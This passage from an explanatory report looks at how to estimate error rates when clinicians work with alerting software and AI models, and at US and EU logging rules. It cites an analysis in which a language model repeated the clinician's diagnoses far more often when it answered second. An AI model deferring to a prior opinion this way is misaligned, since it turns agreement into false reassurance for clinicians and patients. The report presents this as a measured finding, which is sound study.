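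The clinician and the model can make shared errors even if neither influences the other, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose one case in ten is hard. The clinician errs on 50% of hard cases and 5% of the rest, and the model on 30% and 5%. Their overall error rates are again 9.5% and 7.5%. Within each group their errors are independent, but across all cases both fail 1.7% of the time, more than twice the product of their overall rates. Amoei and colleagues cite a classic software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

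Older reliability methods correct for dependence between failures. In Swain and Guttmann's handbook, if *N* is the usual probability of failing at a task, the probability after a related failure is (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 for low dependence, (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 for moderate dependence and (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 for high dependence. With *N* at 9.5%, these give 14%, 22% and 55%. The 20% in the invented audit is close to the figure for moderate dependence, but an analyst without such an audit would have to guess the level, and the guess can greatly change the result. Cohen's pharmacy team estimated that a second pharmacist would miss one in 100 prescriptions entered under the wrong patient's name, while a pharmacist checking their own entry would miss nine in ten.

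Clinicians also change their behaviour when they know that software is checking. Students in Lyell's prescribing experiment missed 49% of dangerous drugs when they knew the software was off, but 78% when it was on and failed to warn them. If software misses 20% of dangerous orders, 10% of all dangerous orders would get past both checks at the first rate and 16% at the second. Multiplying the software's miss rate by the prescribers' miss rate omits another 7%, which would get through because prescribers overrode a correct warning.

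The clinician's opinion can also influence the model if the model sees it before answering. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. If the model answered second, agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either was right.

Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a model, hospitals record clinicians' unaided judgements, run the model on the same information and score both against a reference standard. They suggest rejecting the model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the two erred independently. However, shared errors are so rare that the test needs a very large sample. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000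 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit on its own cases. Hospitals would also need to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because the unaided comparison cannot measure how much clinicians come to depend on it.

### The records an error probability needs

The log should store exactly what the clinician saw, including the wording, along with the version of the rule or model and whether the alert interrupted them. It should also keep the order or plan as it stood before the advice appeared. Without this information, a reviewer cannot tell what the advice was or whether the clinician changed anything because of it.

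The analyst has to find the final action elsewhere in the record. A nurse who cancels an infusion after a pump alert may appear to have heeded it, but Melton and colleagues point out that the nurse can restart the pump in a basic mode that does not check doses. Park and colleagues found that doctors can also re-enter a cancelled prescription. The analyst should therefore fix a period in advance, such as 48 hours, and record what the patient received by the end of it. Where an alert suggests a test or a call, the systems' access records may help. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* relied on such records to trace what physicians did after opening alerts that did not interrupt their work.

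Reviewers then need to judge a random sample of both overrides and acceptances, using only the information available at the time. Part of this review could be automated for some alerts. Masud and colleagues used records of earlier doses to identify allergy warnings that were probably false, although reviewers would still have to check a sample of those labels.

Records of patients who triggered no alert are the hardest to obtain. In the emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, 374,133 medication orders produced 39,286 alerts, so at least 334,000 orders produced none. Suppose the invented hospital's 10,000 alerts came from 100,000 orders, leaving 90,000 unflagged. If reviewers found no missed dangers in a random sample of 300 unflagged orders, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 900 missed dangers, compared with the 1,150 that the software caught. Reviewers could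 learn more by sampling heavily from orders for high-risk drugs and for patients who later deteriorated, then weighting the results as they did for overrides and acceptances.

### What the law requires systems to log

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Its guide *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets out the certification criterion for alerts and predictive tools. For alerts based on established clinical evidence, the software must let users give feedback and must make the data available for export, including the alert, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. This export is close to the log that a human reliability analysis starts from, but it has no field for whether the advice or the action was correct. The feedback requirement does not extend to predictive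 tools such as sepsis scores.

In October 2026, ONC finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that will change this criterion. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the rule will remove 14 certification criteria and revise seven. Most of it takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December, and some parts on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including how well it performs and how the developer tested it. HTI-5 removes that duty and the requirement to manage the tools' risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The facts gave analysts a starting point for estimating alert precision, although they didn't show whether a particular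 alert was right.

US medical device rules come closer to addressing correctness. The Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to analyse the causes of problems and check whether their corrections worked. Liu notes that the rules in force since February 2026 largely continue an earlier duty. This process usually begins with a complaint or another sign of failure, so it would not examine an override that nobody questioned. Liu describes overrides amid alert fatigue as "ambiguous signals that only institutional review can interpret".

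The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Hospitals must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not specify which fields a clinical tool must log. For remote biometric identification, it lists some fields, including who verified a match, but not whether the match was correct. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data after a system is sold, which could lead them to check the system's advice, but the Act does not require anyone to judge each clinician's response.

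As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further delay. Many drug-interaction alerts will probably remain outside the Act even then, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.
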